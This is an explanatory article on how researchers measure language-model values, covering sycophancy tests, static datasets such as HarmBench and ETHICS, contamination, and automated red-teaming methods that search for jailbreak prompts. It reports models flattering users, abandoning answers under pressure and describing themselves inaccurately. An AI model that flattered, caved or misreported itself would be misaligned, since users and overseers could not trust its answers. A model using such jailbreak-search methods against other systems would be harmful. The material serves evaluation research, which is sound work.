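# Automated Red-Teaming and Static Datasets as Sources of Test Items for Language Model Values

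## Values, test items and red-teaming

Automated red-teaming and static datasets are two sources of the questions researchers use to measure the values of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask these models for advice about careers, money, marriages and quarrels, and the advice reflects judgements about what matters. Developers, regulators and outside researchers want to know what those judgements are, preferably before a model is released. They usually find out by sending the model a set of prompts and scoring the replies.

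Such a test consists of *test items*, each a prompt or scenario together with a rule for scoring the response. The *target model* is the model being tested. The *judge* applies the scoring rule, and may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) or another language model. A *static dataset* is a set of items, usually written by hand, that its makers fix before testing and give unchanged to every model. *Automated red-teaming* uses software, usually another language model, to search for inputs that draw out undesired behaviour. Testers can reuse the prompts it finds as test items.

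### Four senses of having a value

Researchers in this field mostly define values by behaviour. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, defines a value as any normative consideration (one about what ought to be) that appears to influence a reply to a subjective question. The study found 3,307 values in 308,210 conversations. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, while others, such as "filial piety", were rare. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to apply psychological testing to language models, also treats a value as a systematic pattern in responses and makes no claim about an inner state behind it. Many studies use a much shorter list, the ten basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which include security, achievement and benevolence.

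This definition avoids an argument about machine minds, but it leaves open which behaviour counts. If a user who wants flattery asks a chatbot for its opinion of a weak short story they wrote and are plainly proud of, "the model values honesty" could mean any of four things, and each needs a different kind of test item.

| Sense | Item | What the judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what people value | The model sees four possible replies to the writer and picks the most honest one | Whether the pick is right |
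| Stating a value | The model rates how important frank feedback is when a user hopes for praise | The rating |
| Acting on the value | The model gets the story and the request for an opinion, with no mention of honesty | Whether the praise fits the story |
| Holding to it under pressure | The model has given a frank opinion, and the user answers that everyone else loved the story | Whether the opinion shifts without a new reason |

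Models do well on the recognition item. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 four-choice questions, in which each option expressed a different Schwartz value. When the researchers named a value and asked which option fitted it best, four models chose correctly 88.7% of the time. Human experts scored 91.3% on a sample of 50 questions.

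We can infer little about how a model will act from its ability to recognise a value. The same researchers gave ten models a standard questionnaire on the Schwartz values, let them choose freely in the Reddit scenarios, and compared the two profiles. The mean correlation was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For 47 human participants it was 0.41, so people also show a gap between the values they profess and those they act on.

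A questionnaire and a Reddit dilemma differ in subject as well as form, and the difference in subject could by itself lower the correlation. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, removed that difference by using each of 4,941 dilemmas twice. The model first marked which of the ten values good advice should encourage or discourage, and then, separately, wrote the advice. A judge model labelled the values in the advice. On a scale where random labels score about 0.30, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.45. Reasoning step by step before replying lowered the score for three of the four models in the study. Judging errors may explain part of the shortfall, since the judge's labels matched those of human annotators at a kappa of about 0.62 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

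The form of the question matters at least as much. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared the rankings of 16 values that 24 models stated in answers to abstract questions with the rankings they enacted in dilemmas. When both formats forced a choice, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "depends" or "equal preference" to the abstract questions, because its weaker preferences dropped out of the ranking. When the dilemmas offered those options too, many models made so few firm choices that the correlation fell to zero or below. Any single measure of the gap between a model's stated and enacted values therefore depends on the answer options offered.

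### The flattery example in practice

Flattery is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The term covers several different measurements. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) lists tests of how often a model repeats the user's preferred answer, how quickly it changes position over several turns, and how much it validates the user's self-image.

For the acting sense, *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's praise is excessive. A judge model goes through the reply sentence by sentence and adds up the praise. A formula then estimates how much praise was warranted by subtracting the quality expected of that user from the quality of their contribution, so a five-year-old who gets a sum right warrants more praise than an engineer who does. The score is the excess, max(0, praise given − praise warranted),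 so a reply with too little praise scores zero. GPT-5.4 over-praised in 15.1% of its replies and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 12.0%. Claude's rate was 0.3% on chemistry questions but 41.9% on moral reasoning, where there is no answer key to limit the praise.

Scoring requires someone to judge how much praise is warranted, and people differ. Two schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, agreed with each other about excessive praise at a kappa of 0.58, and with the researchers at an average of 0.45. Every item in the test is scored on this judgment, so the disagreement affects them all.

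Testing whether a model holds to a value requires a longer item and a control. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes a design in which the model reads a first-person account of something the narrator did, in a conversation that already contains a verdict attributed to the model, either "wrong" or "acceptable". The user then adds either a line of pressure or a neutral line and asks for a final answer. The neutral line shows how often verdicts change without pressure, and only change beyond that rate counts as giving way. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, put the same everyday moral dilemmas to the same models three times and found that the models gave inconsistent verdicts in 4–13% of cases.

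Firmness is also not always a virtue, since a model that never changes its answers cannot take a correction. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) pushed nine models both towards and away from the answer in the key, citing experts or a majority but offering no argument. On factual questions, the models gave up a wrong answer 40.2% of the time and a right one 31.8% of the time. On moral questions, the two rates were almost equal, at 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot tell good moral pressure from bad. Another explanation is possible, because before any pressure the models matched the moral key only 50.3% of the time on two-choice questions, which is about chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the key, "towards" and "away" are arbitrary labels and the two rates should be equal. The models are also well behind current ones.

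*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether twelve models could predict their own behaviour on nine behavioural tests. When models made predictions from a description of the situation, the predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.04. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would abandon a correct answer under user pushback 0% of the time in every school subject, but the measured rate varied by subject. Showing models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" gave a similar 0.28. Models also described themselves more favourably than they described AI agents in general. Items of the stating kind are therefore poor evidence about acting or holding, and their errors tend to favour the model.

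### Red-teaming, jailbreaks and attack success rates

Red-teaming means acting as a system's adversary to find its weak points. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, quote the definition in a 2023 US executive order: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". People can do this by hand, software can do it, or people can write a first batch of prompts and have software generate more from them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that the field has no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria.

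Much red-teaming concerns *jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a change to a harmful request that makes a model more likely to comply with it, such as adding text or switching to an unusual encoding. The usual summary figure is the *attack success rate*, the share of the original harmful requests for which the judge records a success under a stated rule for counting attempts. If a tester starts from 200 harmful requests and the judge records a success on 30 of them, the rate is 15%. The rate depends heavily on what the judge counts as a success, and a 2024 survey, *Against The Achilles' Heel*, notes that this is the main way studies differ.

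Of the four senses, a plain harmful request tests acting and a jailbreak tests holding. The industry consortium MLCommons builds its tests on this distinction. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) explains that version 0.5 ran a system on unmodified safety prompts for a baseline and then tested it under attack. A model that refuses every plain request but complies under attack has a different weakness from one that complies without an attack, and a single score would hide that difference.

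### Search and measurement

Red-teaming began as a search for failures, and finding one is enough for the search to succeed. While red-teaming GPT-4o's speech mode, OpenAI's testers found instances in which the model, unprompted, answered in an imitation of the user's voice. This needed fixing regardless of how often it happened. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains the reasoning in terms of odds. If a procedure for testing whether a model can produce a certain harmful output at all raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model can produce it by 1/ε. If false alarms occur one time in a hundred, the odds increase a hundredfold.

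A search can also explore areas that no dataset covers yet. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account by Microsoft's red team, says that red-teaming "is not safety benchmarking", because a benchmark (a standard test set) can measure only harms that someone has already thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that red teams can adapt to the system they are testing, but warns that finding nothing does not show that the risk is low.

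Measurement, unlike search, aims to estimate how often something happens. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) frames jailbreaking as a question of how often attacks succeed and under which changes to the prompt. A red team's freedom to adapt its prompts helps it find failures but makes it harder to estimate how common they are. Suppose a red team sends 1,000 prompts to a writing assistant and gets false praise in response to 300 of them. This doesn't show that the assistant flatters 30% of its users, because the team will have dropped the prompts that led nowhere and tried variations on those that worked. The 30% reflects the team's skill and patience as well as the model.

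To measure flattery, the tester must first define a population of situations, such as requests sent to one particular service for an opinion on the user's own writing. The tester must then draw items from that population by a rule that ignores whether the model fails them. Kaur points out that the resulting rate depends on the model and also on the procedure for eliciting the behaviour, the scoring rule, the sampling, and the threat model, meaning the assumptions about who is attacking and how.

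In practice, red-teaming and testing overlap. After red-teamers found gaps in DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, the company had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs and turned the enlarged set into a repeatable test. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that red-teaming used to yield qualitative findings and now increasingly yields rates, which people then use to rank systems. Because red-teaming is a search for failures, anyone who ranks systems by these rates first needs to argue that the rates support the comparison.

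### Reliability and validity

In psychometrics, the science of psychological measurement, *reliability* is the extent to which a test gives the same result when repeated under conditions that should make no difference. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that superficial rewording changed a model's moral verdict in 7.5% of cases, barely more often than repeating the same question did. Retelling the same events from another person's point of view changed it in 24.3%. Different structured formats for asking the question produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time.

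A test can be perfectly reliable but uninformative. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, imagine a scoring scheme that assigns equal probability to every answer whatever the question, so its results never vary. *Validity* is the extent to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Three kinds matter most for value tests.

*Content validity* is the extent to which a test's items belong to the domain being tested and represent it. A flattery test made only of short stories would miss business plans, essays and moral opinions. The chemistry and moral-reasoning figures for Claude show how much the choice of material can change the result. Ye and colleagues report that researchers rarely check the content validity of model-written items.

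*Concurrent validity* is the extent to which the score agrees with other measures of the same thing taken at about the same time. Value questionnaires have low concurrent validity. When Shen and colleagues compared models' survey answers with the models' ratings of concrete actions in matching scenarios, most correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3.

*Known-groups validity* is the extent to which a test separates models already known from independent evidence to differ in the value. A tester could instruct one copy of a model to flatter and another to be blunt, then check that their scores differ widely. This check is easy to pass, and a test that passes it may still fail to separate two ordinary chatbots that differ only slightly in how much they flatter.

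## Static datasets and why they age

Researchers mostly measure a model's values with static datasets. In the simplest scheme, a judge marks each response 1 if it accords with the value being tested and 0 if not, and the score is the average mark. *Raising the Bar* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) treats this average as an estimate of *value conformity*, or how reliably a model's responses accord with a stated set of values. The quality of the estimate depends on the test items, and four kinds of item are common.

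### Four kinds of fixed item

Some datasets test whether a model can predict human moral judgements. ETHICS, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, has more than 130,000 scenarios about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. Crowd workers wrote most of them, often in sets that differ by only a few words. In one pair, a man either holds a lift door for someone running towards it or presses the button to close it. Other workers relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers removed those with low agreement. Longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement.

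ETHICS tests whether a model has values in the first of the four senses, knowing what people value. The best model of 2020 averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test items and 47.9% on a harder set, but the models of that time are now only of historical interest. ETHICS leaves out disputed cases, which gives it a clear answer key but also removes the cases in which a model would have to choose between values. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with the same categories, also leaves out scenarios that people disagree about.

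Text-continuation items test how a model acts. For *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from web pages, cut each in half and had language models continue the first half 25 times. Perspective API, a commercial classifier, then scored each continuation from 0 to 1 for toxicity, defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language. A model failed an item if at least one of its 25 continuations scored 0.5 or higher. OpenAI's GPT-3 failed on 87% of the toxic openings and half of the non-toxic ones. Classifiers like Perspective API are known to overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority identity.

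Psychological questionnaires normally measure only the values a model states. Ren, Ye and colleagues (2024) tried to get closer to behaviour in *ValueBench*. They collected 44 questionnaires covering 453 value dimensions and had a language model reword each statement as a request for advice. For example, a statement about enjoying a structured life becomes a question about whether to live that way. The target model answers freely, and GPT-4 Turbo rates from 0 to 10 how far the answer leans towards "yes". If the original statement opposed the value, the rating is subtracted from 10. Each value's score is the average over its items. Human annotators and GPT-4 Turbo agreed on which of two answers leaned further towards "yes" in 80% of sampled cases.

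Ren and colleagues prefer to test models' advice rather than their self-ratings because the two can disagree. But a question like "Should I do this?" still makes the value choice obvious, unlike the request for an opinion of a short story.

The fourth kind is a list of harmful requests. AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), includes 500 harmful instructions, and any attempt by the model to comply counts as a failure. *HarmBench* (2024) has 510 harmful behaviours. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of four AI companies, then hand-wrote requests that would break laws or widely held norms. They dropped or altered requests that many people might make for innocent reasons, and they wanted requests that a search engine could not satisfy. In a small check, one of the researchers found answers online for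 10 of 20 sampled AdvBench requests and for none of 20 HarmBench requests that came with specific background text.

The HarmBench judge counts a model's attempt at a harmful task as a safety failure even if the attempt is incompetent, such as harmful code that does not run. This keeps a weak model from looking safe because it is weak. The requests test how a model acts when they are sent unchanged.

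### Where static sets and automation meet

Few tests are wholly static or wholly automated. HarmBench has a fixed list of behaviours to test for, but the prompts can vary. A red-teaming method turns each behaviour into one or more prompts, the target model responds, and a classifier checks whether the response shows the behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues compared 18 such methods, most of them automated. One method sends each request unchanged, and HarmBench used this way is an ordinary static dataset. The other methods use the list as the starting point for a search.

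Red-teaming also supplies material for fixed datasets. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI asks its human red-teamers to record each prompt and response in a standard format, with a category and a risk level, partly so that it can use the best ones as seeds for repeatable automated tests, as it did for DALL-E 3. Some findings lead to entirely new tests. After red-teamers noticed that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in encodings such as Base64, OpenAI built evaluations of whether one model could encode a message that another could decode. OpenAI turns findings into automated tests largely because expert red-teaming is slow and expensive, and its results may no longer hold once the model changes.

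Anthropic's tests of longer conversations fall between static datasets and automated red-teaming. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used 98 fixed test cases, each with its own scoring rules, and had another Claude model play the user. Anthropic ran each case ten times with different combinations of persona, tone and situation, so the wording varied.

### Leaks into training data

Language models learn from text on the web, where researchers also publish their datasets, so a model's training data can include test items. This problem is called *contamination*. RealToxicityPrompts had it from the start, because its sentences came from an open copy of the text collection OpenAI used to train GPT-2.

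*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists forms of leakage other than exact copies, including paraphrased items, exposure to solution patterns, descriptions of the test and repeated public discussion of it. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies from the training data leaves most of these in place. Detection methods that are good at finding verbatim copies also do worse on paraphrases. *EvalSafetyGap* therefore recommends treating "no contamination detected" as a result about one detection method with one level of access, not as proof that the data is clean.

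How a static dataset ages depends on the kind of item it contains. ETHICS has an answer key, so a model that has memorised it can score well with no grasp of morality. AdvBench has no key worth memorising, because refusal is always the right answer, but a developer can train a model to refuse these particular requests, or similar ones, and raise its score without changing its behaviour on other requests. Mazeika and colleagues forbid developers to tune models on HarmBench's 410 test behaviours and set aside 100 others for development, but this rule depends on developers' cooperation.

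*Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence of contamination in questionnaires. It tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models almost perfectly identified which trait or value each item measures, with an average score of 0.94 out of 1. GPT-5 restored an item's blanked-out key word 79% of the time, against an average of 39% for all the models. When told to answer so as to reach a particular score, GPT-5 missed the target by 0.10 points on average, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by about 1.7. Contamination was worst for a common personality questionnaire and for PVQ-40, which measures the Schwartz values.

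These results vary in strength. Someone who had never seen a personality questionnaire could guess that an item about being "reserved" concerns extraversion, so the 0.94 may reflect understanding more than memory. Models asked to recite items from their numbers alone came, on average, no closer to the original wording than a short definition of the trait does. GPT-5's success at filling in the missing words is better evidence of memorisation. Its accuracy in reaching a target score shows it can produce whatever profile someone asks for, though Han and colleagues did not test whether models shape their profiles without being told to.

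### Scores that bunch at the top

A dataset can also age without leaking, through *saturation*, when nearly all models get nearly the same top score and the test no longer separates them. Jiang and colleagues call the combined effect of leakage and saturation the *evaluation chronoeffect*, and they therefore generate new items to suit each model. They report that successive versions of GPT produced less and less toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts, but that newer datasets drew much more harmful output from a single version of GPT-3.5 than RealToxicityPrompts did.

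This is good evidence that a clean result on RealToxicityPrompts does not mean a model is harmless in general. It is weaker evidence about why the scores improved. Leaked items could have caused the improvement, but so could real progress at continuing sentences politely. The newer datasets also use different tasks, so part of the gap may come from their content rather than their age.

Developers have since reported saturation in their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, described the company's standard set of disallowed requests as "relatively saturated" and no longer useful for tracking small changes. OpenAI planned to stop publishing results on it. Scores on the company's fixed jailbreak test were also close to the maximum, with GPT-5's reasoning version giving safe responses to at least 99.5% of prompts in each of its four categories.

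Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 has a similar cluster of scores. On single harmful requests about child safety, four Claude models gave harmless responses between 99.65% and 99.95% of the time. These scores still show a difference between models, since the failure rates range from 0.05% to 0.35%, a sevenfold gap that exceeds the stated margins of error. Harder tests do not always separate models better. On the harder multi-turn tests, the same models scored between 96% and 99%, with margins of error of two or three points, which are too wide to rank them.

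The more serious problem is that a saturated set overstates value conformity. If a list contains 95 blunt harmful requests and five disguised ones, a model that refuses every blunt request and complies with every disguised one scores 95%. Yet if most people with bad intentions disguise their requests, the model will help most of them. Real lists lean towards blunt requests. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench greatly over-represent openly alarming words and phrases, which even unskilled wrongdoers seldom use. A model can do well on such items by reacting to the wording.

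### Keeping a fixed set useful

One remedy for leakage is to keep part of the test secret. WinoGrande's developers never published the answers to the test items in their commonsense reasoning dataset. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that later research found that large training collections probably did not include those items. Secrecy is only a partial defence. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that even restricted test sets can reach training data indirectly, for example when one model learns from another's outputs. Secrecy also does not prevent saturation, since models can become good at the task. It makes validity harder to check as well, because outsiders who cannot read the items have to trust that they represent the domain.

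Another remedy is to replace the items periodically. OpenAI moved to Production Benchmarks, multi-turn conversations that resemble difficult cases from real use, and still used them for GPT-5.4. In October 2025 it also created test sets for newer concerns such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. Anthropic says it continually expands its multi-turn tests and does not intend them as static benchmarks. Academic researchers often keep using the old sets. For example, *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) still uses AdvBench and HarmBench to test safety.

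Scores on a replacement dataset can't be compared directly with scores on the old one. OpenAI made the Production Benchmarks harder on purpose and expected lower scores, so a drop from the old set to the new one does not mean that a model has got worse. To measure progress across the change, a tester has to run old and new models on the same set.

Software can do much of the rebuilding. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) started from 200 HarmBench requests and ran existing attack algorithms against four small open models. They kept the prompts that worked on the most models as a new static set and tested it on ten other models. The most aggressive rebuilt set succeeded 81.8% of the time, compared with an average of 18.4% for the unmodified HarmBench requests. When the set becomes outdated, the researchers can rerun the process with newer models and attacks.

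Zhang and colleagues also counted the pairs of models that each set separates, meaning pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. The original requests separated 34 of the 45 pairs. The most aggressive rebuilt set separated only 32, because a set that nearly every model fails is also saturated. A gentler selection rule, which spread the prompts evenly over the 200 requests, succeeded 73.3% of the time and separated 38 pairs, so its weaker attacks were better items for comparing models.

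Rebuilt and hand-written sets both give every model the same prompts. An automated red-teamer that attacks each model separately writes different prompts for each, often with unequal amounts of computing. Zhang and colleagues note that small changes in its settings can greatly alter the success rate. With a static set, a difference in scores has fewer possible causes, although unequal exposure to leaked items is still one. Fixed items also let researchers track one behaviour over time. Anthropic tests political even-handedness with 1,350 published pairs of requests on 150 topics, where the two requests in a pair ask for the same thing from opposite sides. It has applied the set to models as recent as Claude Sonnet 5.5.

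A fixed set can also track behaviour in real use if its items resemble that use. OpenAI measured sycophancy with a fixed set of messages modelled on ChatGPT traffic, and the score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early trials with users, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The close match is partly luck, because a score and a prevalence are different quantities, but the fixed set correctly indicated the direction and rough size of the change.

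## How automated red-teaming produces test items

An automated red-teamer finds its prompts by trial and error. A language model, the *item generator*, writes a prompt. The target model answers, a judge scores the answer for the behaviour the tester is looking for, and the generator uses the score to write the next prompt. After thousands of rounds, the tester keeps the prompts whose answers scored well. The survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* treats all such systems as searches that differ in the prompts they can reach, their goal, and how they move from one prompt to the next.

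Most published systems look for toxic or dangerous replies, but the loop works for any behaviour that a judge can score. A tester looking for flattery could have the generator write messages in which users ask for an opinion of their own work, and have the judge score each reply for unearned praise.

### What the search rewards

If only the judge's score counts, the generator tends to find one trick and repeat it, or to drift into gibberish. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, therefore train the generator on a sum of several terms. Leaving out a small bonus for randomness, it tries to maximise the average of

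R(y) + λN(x) − βU(x)

where x is the prompt and y is the target model's reply. R(y) is the judge's score, for example the probability a classifier assigns to the reply being toxic. N(x) is a novelty bonus, which is larger the less the prompt resembles earlier ones. U(x) is a penalty for unnatural text. The tester sets the weights λ and β.

The penalty usually compares the generator with an ordinary language model. If the generator writes a certain prompt once in every 100 tries and the ordinary model would write it once in a million, the ratio is 10,000, and the penalty is its natural logarithm, about 9.2. The average penalty over everything the generator writes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Without the penalty, the search could settle on strings of characters that trigger failures in the target model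 but that no user would type.

### Sampling and reinforcement learning

Much later work builds on *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which used DeepMind's Gopher model to generate questions for a chatbot based on the same model. A smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, classified each reply as offensive or not.

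In the simplest method, sampling, the researchers asked Gopher for a list of questions to put to someone and collected half a million. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them (3.7%). The researchers then used these results to produce harder questions. One method put five earlier questions into the generator's instructions as examples, strongly favouring those that had drawn offensive replies. A question whose reply scored 0.9 for offensiveness was about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one whose reply scored 0.1. Another method trained the generator on the successful questions.

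The most aggressive method was reinforcement learning, which trains the generator to write questions that earn higher rewards based on the judge's score. With the weakest penalty for unnatural text, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because training had rewarded the generator for asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. This is *mode collapse*, in which a generator converges on one or a few successful patterns.

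The 3.7% and 40% figures are for the same chatbot and differ only because the questions were generated by different methods. A stronger penalty balanced variety and difficulty better, producing questions about as varied and difficult as those written by paid human adversaries. The human questions were themselves offensive more often (36%, against at most 19% for the generated ones), and Perez and colleagues conclude that people and software find different failures.

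### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues say mode collapse happens because reinforcement learning pushes a generator towards the prompts that already get the highest reward, and because nothing in the reward favours untried prompts. They add a novelty bonus, which compares each new prompt with all the earlier ones by shared runs of words and by the similarity of numerical representations of their meaning. A prompt loses its bonus as the generator repeats it, so the generator has to try different prompts.

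Simpler remedies worked less well than the bonus. Making the generator's word choice more random increased variety, but by much less. A heavier penalty for unnatural text also increased variety, but it made the prompts less effective because it kept the generator close to a model that was bad at red-teaming. Rewarding variety in the target's replies also failed, because a generator can get varied replies by repeating the same prompts.

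The researchers also tried their method on Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which had given no toxic replies on a fixed set of prompts. Using a generator with only 137 million parameters, the search found 196 prompts that drew replies a classifier labelled toxic. This suggests that search can find failures a static dataset misses, although some of the published examples are doubtful. In one, the user asks a garbled question about being a doctor, and the model replies that medicine is not a realistic career for the user, who is "a language model and not a human being". The classifier rated this reply 94% likely to be toxic, though it is confused rather than toxic. A search that rewards high scores will find the classifier's mistakes along with the target model's, and a novelty bonus rewards it for finding many different ones.

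### One cell for each kind of prompt

Another way to prevent collapse is to decide in advance what kinds of prompt the search must produce. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses an archive laid out as a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective prompt found so far for that combination.

In each round, the system picks a stored prompt at random and a different cell as its destination, favouring cells whose current prompt is weak. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the destination's risk category and then its style. If the result is too similar to the original, the system discards it. Otherwise the target model answers it, and a judge compares that answer with the answer to the cell's current prompt. The cell then stores whichever prompt drew the less safe answer. The researchers prefer comparisons to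 numerical scores partly because once a prompt has the maximum score, the search cannot identify a better one.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the prompts in the archive succeeded against two Llama models, and 98% against two weaker ones. The search did better when it moved prompts between cells than when it wrote each prompt from scratch or rewrote prompts only within their own cells, because a prompt about one crime is often a good starting point for a prompt about another.

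The similarity check lowers the success rate somewhat. It discards about 24% of the rewrites. Without it, 99% of the final prompts succeed, but their overlap in wording rises from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means heavy repetition, because the system puts near-copies of its best prompts into many cells. A full archive can therefore still contain little variety. The cell labels also need checking, since they record the instructions given to the rewriting model, and no classifier confirms that the model followed them.

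With one prompt per cell, the archive yields at most 100 items. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) instead keeps every prompt that scores above a threshold. This produced about 10,418 prompts against one target, compared with 100 from the original method. Dang, Ngo and Hy report that variety stayed about the same, but they measured it on a version with one prompt per cell because the calculation was too slow for the full collection. The figure therefore does not show how varied the 10,418 prompts are.

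### Starting from a list of risks

An archive with ten risk categories can miss risks that fall between them. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes HARM, a system that starts from a much finer list, with eight broad categories divided into 71 areas, 274 groups and 2,255 specific descriptors. Under misinformation, for example, "technology myths" includes "modern tech", which includes "5G". OpenAI's GPT-4 filled in most of the list, using an existing catalogue of social biases as a template.

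HARM then works from the top down. It draws a few descriptors, favouring those it has used least, and asks a language model to write questions about them in one of six styles, such as a direct question, a role-play or a moral dilemma. The resulting 128,766 questions are still spread unevenly, with about 33 per descriptor for bias and 118 for unethical behaviour, so an average over all the questions counts some topics far more than others.

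Zhang and colleagues compared HARM with BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset, by sorting the 148 self-harm prompts in BeaverTails under HARM's descriptors. Most fell under a few descriptors, such as suicide, and almost none concerned emotional harm. HARM has about 10,000 self-harm questions across the whole range of descriptors. The comparison favours HARM because it uses HARM's own categories, but it still shows that a dataset can include a topic while testing only its most obvious part.

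HARM generates these questions without a target model, so it does not select them for having caused a failure. It searches for failures afterwards, when a second model, trained on 38,961 conversations between human red-teamers and chatbots, starts from one of the questions and writes the follow-up messages. At each turn this model proposes several messages, and the one that draws the least safe reply is used to train the model's next version. Every target model gets the same opening questions, but the follow-up messages depend on its replies.

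### Goals written in plain language

Jailbreak methods search for transformations of a base request, such as a new wording or setting. The result works as a test item only if the underlying request stays the same. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds this condition into the reward for its generator. The reward rises when a prompt succeeds against several target models at once and when a judge model finds the original meaning intact, and it falls when the prompt resembles the generator's earlier successes. The first and last parts correspond to the judge score and novelty bonus described earlier, while the check on meaning replaces the general penalty for unnatural text.

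These systems need a judge for the behaviour before the search can begin. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) try to remove this requirement in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. The tester describes a goal in ordinary language, and a large model writes specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for deciding whether a reply achieves the goal. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, learns to write attacks from these materials. Its reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, with 0.2 subtracted for output that the software cannot read.

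The researchers trained it on 15 goals, mostly kinds of abusive or sexual content, and its success rate on those goals rose from 33.89% to 85%. On six goals not used in training, all about computer code, the rate rose modestly, from 20.87% to 29.35%. The two results are not directly comparable, because a language model with a rubric judged the trained goals while pattern-matching programs judged the new ones. On some of the new goals every version scored zero, because the large model had changed the goal so much while elaborating it that the attacks aimed at something the program did not check for.

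The trained model's attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's. Adding a reward for variety helped in some runs and made others collapse. Nobody in this study tried a goal such as "praise bad writing". The method could in principle accept such a goal, but the tester would first have to check that the generated examples and rubric still describe flattery and not, say, ordinary politeness.

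### From raw output to a set of items

A search produces a set of prompts, many of them near-copies, with labels from an imperfect judge. To turn these prompts into a test, someone has to remove the duplicates, check the labels and decide how difficult the items should be.

Checking labels matters most when failures are rare. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 prompts, the target model fails on 20, and the judge catches all 20 but also wrongly flags 3% of the good replies. About 29 of the 49 prompts labeled successful would then be mistakes. Perez and colleagues recommend using a judge with many false alarms only to select candidates for other classifiers or people to confirm. Judges also make these mistakes when failures are common. When Samvelyan and colleagues searched for prompts that led models to help with cyberattacks, the automatic judge counted every prompt in the final archives as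 a success, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%.

*SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole process. It started with two million harmful prompts, 47.6% from existing datasets, 30.9% from language models and 21.5% from websites. Seven AI agents, each a language model with its own task and tools, then processed the prompts in about four days.

| Agent | Task | Hours |
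|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Puts the texts into one format and drops very short ones | 0.05 |
| Categorisation | Sorts prompts into 7 areas, 51 categories and 265 subcategories | 5.4 |
| Generation | Writes more prompts for thinly covered categories | 33.6 |
| Augmentation | Rewrites prompts in different voices and translates them into eight languages | 20.7 |
| Deduplication | Removes prompts that are too similar to others | 4.9 |
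| Filtration | Removes prompts that no sampled model fails | 24.6 |
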